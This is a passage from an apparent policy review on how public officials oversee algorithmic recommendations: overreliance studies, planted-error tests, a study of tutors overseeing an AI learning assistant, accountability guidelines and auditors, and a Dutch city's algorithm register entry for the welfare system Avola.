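A first decision can also make a person harder to persuade. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after the researchers allowed for whether the AI was right (odds ratio 0.58). The analysis was exploratory and the group was small. If the result holds for officials, confident officials who decide first would adopt fewer of a tool's errors but also keep more of their own.

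Requiring officials to decide before they see the algorithm's recommendation would use up most of the time an agency hoped to save, because they would have to read the whole file. An agency could save more time by applying the requirement to only a random tenth of cases. It could also use those cases to measure how well officials decide without help, which it needs to know before it can tell whether the tool improves their decisions.

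An agency can measure overreliance more directly by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many an official accepts. If she accepts 12 of 20, her true acceptance rate for errors of that kind is probably between 36% and 81%, too wide a range for judging her individually. If her whole office accepts 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%, and the agency can compare offices or see whether a lower target helps. The result applies only to the kinds of error the agency plants. The agency also has to stop each false decision before it reaches a claimant, and officials who suspect a test may reject sound advice.

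Officials may check more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify their decisions, as participants did in the flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned to test this in public administration (*Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*). They would repeat their Dutch experiment on selective adherence, telling a random group of participants beforehand that they would be accountable for their decisions. Their conference abstract gives no results.

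What officials expect to have to justify may matter as much as whether they expect to justify anything. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) examined how workers' concern for their image affects their use of AI. Workers in its "public" condition relied on AI recommendations four percentage points less, and their final answers were 2.8 points less accurate. An official who thinks agreeing with software makes her look lazy might similarly reject good advice. Her manager could reduce that risk by asking which evidence in the file supports her decision, rather than whether she agreed with the tool.

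### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, while officials may review the same tool's output for years. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

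The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced a revised interface that, among other changes, let tutors filter conversations, share them with one another and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to adjust the assistant once. Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing them created a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, and all but one rated their connection with other people as no better or worse than before.

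Better software also could not settle what the tutors were supposed to enforce. One tutor noticed having criticised the assistant for a fault in one conversation and for the opposite fault in another. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues argue that an interface can show people where they disagree, but someone with authority has to decide what counts as an error. A benefits agency would face the same problem when rechecking accepted cases, because two caseworkers who interpret "irregular income" differently will count different errors.

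The study examined how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, and eight tutors cannot represent public officials. It does suggest that telling officials what happened after they reported an error would be a practical addition to the measures above, because the tutors had expected visible results to make the repetition easier to bear.

### Accountability to the public and through auditors

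Even if an agency tested its staff and software before adopting a tool, as Green proposes, citizens would still have to take its word for the results. Public-sector guidelines on AI often promise accountability, so Loi and Spielkamp examined what 16 of them require. From 172 documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory, they selected those issued by public bodies or written for the public sector. One researcher coded the texts.

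Under the guidelines, agencies should establish who is in charge at each stage, document and test their systems, train staff, consult experts and prepare for failures. Some also recommend letting people contest decisions and compensating them for harm. Loi and Spielkamp call much of this internal control. It helps an agency find out who was responsible for a mistake, but it amounts to accountability only if someone outside the agency is entitled to answers and someone can impose a sanction. They found little awareness of this in the guidelines, which usually present accountability as a goal without explaining who owes what to whom. An agency could therefore run and document a training course without anyone outside having the right to ask whether officials caught more errors afterwards.

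Loi and Spielkamp distinguish two ways of providing that right. In direct public accountability, citizens are entitled to the information, and the agency addresses it to them. In indirect public accountability, the law entitles auditors to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and the courts can penalise an agency that refuses or lies. The auditors must in turn answer to the public for their work, because otherwise involving more people would only make it harder to tell who is responsible.

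The model for auditing algorithms is the financial audit, in which the law requires companies to open their accounts to auditors who are themselves supervised. Loi and Spielkamp concede in a footnote that this kind of auditing often fails, "sometimes spectacularly". They also consider audits that private companies commission voluntarily, which create accountability only if a company's reputation depends on how well it really controls its systems, since customers cannot punish it in any other way. A public agency's clients often cannot go elsewhere, so its auditors need legal powers.

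Several arguments for publishing information depend on what the public does with it. Publicity may deter misconduct, but the press and public will pay attention to only a few systems. It may attract useful criticism, but a small group of experts might supply that just as well. It may help people choose whether to use a system, but a benefit claimant rarely has that choice. Loi and Spielkamp think these doubts do not affect their argument from democratic self-government, because it does not depend on results. Their argument also does not require every citizen to read technical documents, since legislators can give auditors the power to read them.

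Auditors could also examine individual files and other material that an agency cannot publish. They could ask for a random sample of accepted recommendations, the time officials spent on each and the result of a second review. However, an agency that has never counted its errors can truthfully answer that it does not know how many it has made. The auditors' right to ask therefore has to come with a duty on agencies to keep the records needed to answer.

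### A register entry that says a caseworker decides

Algorithm registers are public lists in which agencies describe the software they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which listed 18 systems in use. They focused on Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare benefits and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. Eight people took part: four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations.

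The entry for Avola identifies the data and legal provisions it uses and explains how to complain. It emphasises that Avola does not decide anything automatically and that caseworkers have the final say, but it does not describe the conditions in which they decide. One participant pointed out that caseworkers might lack the time to disagree with Avola, or might have to justify each disagreement in a report for quality assurance staff. The study did not observe caseworkers, so it does not establish that this happens, but a resident who reads the entry cannot rule it out.

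The entry also records that the city assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but it gives only the word "Yes" for each assessment and doesn't say who took part or what they found. De Troya and colleagues obtained the fundamental rights assessment from the city. They found no evidence of a rights violation in it, but no error rate either. The city answered the form's question about how it measured errors by saying they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers think the city probably lacked the expertise or resources to complete the assessment properly.

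Avola follows rules that people wrote, so a caseworker may regard its output as simply the law. De Troya and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario, from a safety analysis, in which this leads to missed errors. If a government database contains an old address or income, Avola can apply the correct rule to the wrong facts, and a caseworker who trusts the rule may not question the facts. The city may then treat the resulting complaints one at a time and never notice that they have the same cause. The register contains nothing that would help an outsider judge how likely this is.

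Registers still have some value. De Troya and colleagues cite Nieuwenhuizen's finding that keeping a register can prompt an agency to take stock of its systems and their risks. The entries also give outsiders a place to start. Participants thought journalists, researchers and campaign groups were more likely than benefit claimants to follow up an entry with a freedom of information request.

A Dutch municipal ombudsman comes close to the auditor that Loi and Spielkamp describe. The city council appoints the ombudsman and receives their reports, and the city must cooperate with investigations. But the assessment of Avola mentions "legal tests" without describing them and contains no error figures, so an ombudsman who obtained it might still be unable to tell a claimant whether the caseworker had reason to doubt the result. The register would better support its claim of human control if it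 included the number of cases each caseworker handles in a day and the share of accepted recommendations that a second review found wrong.
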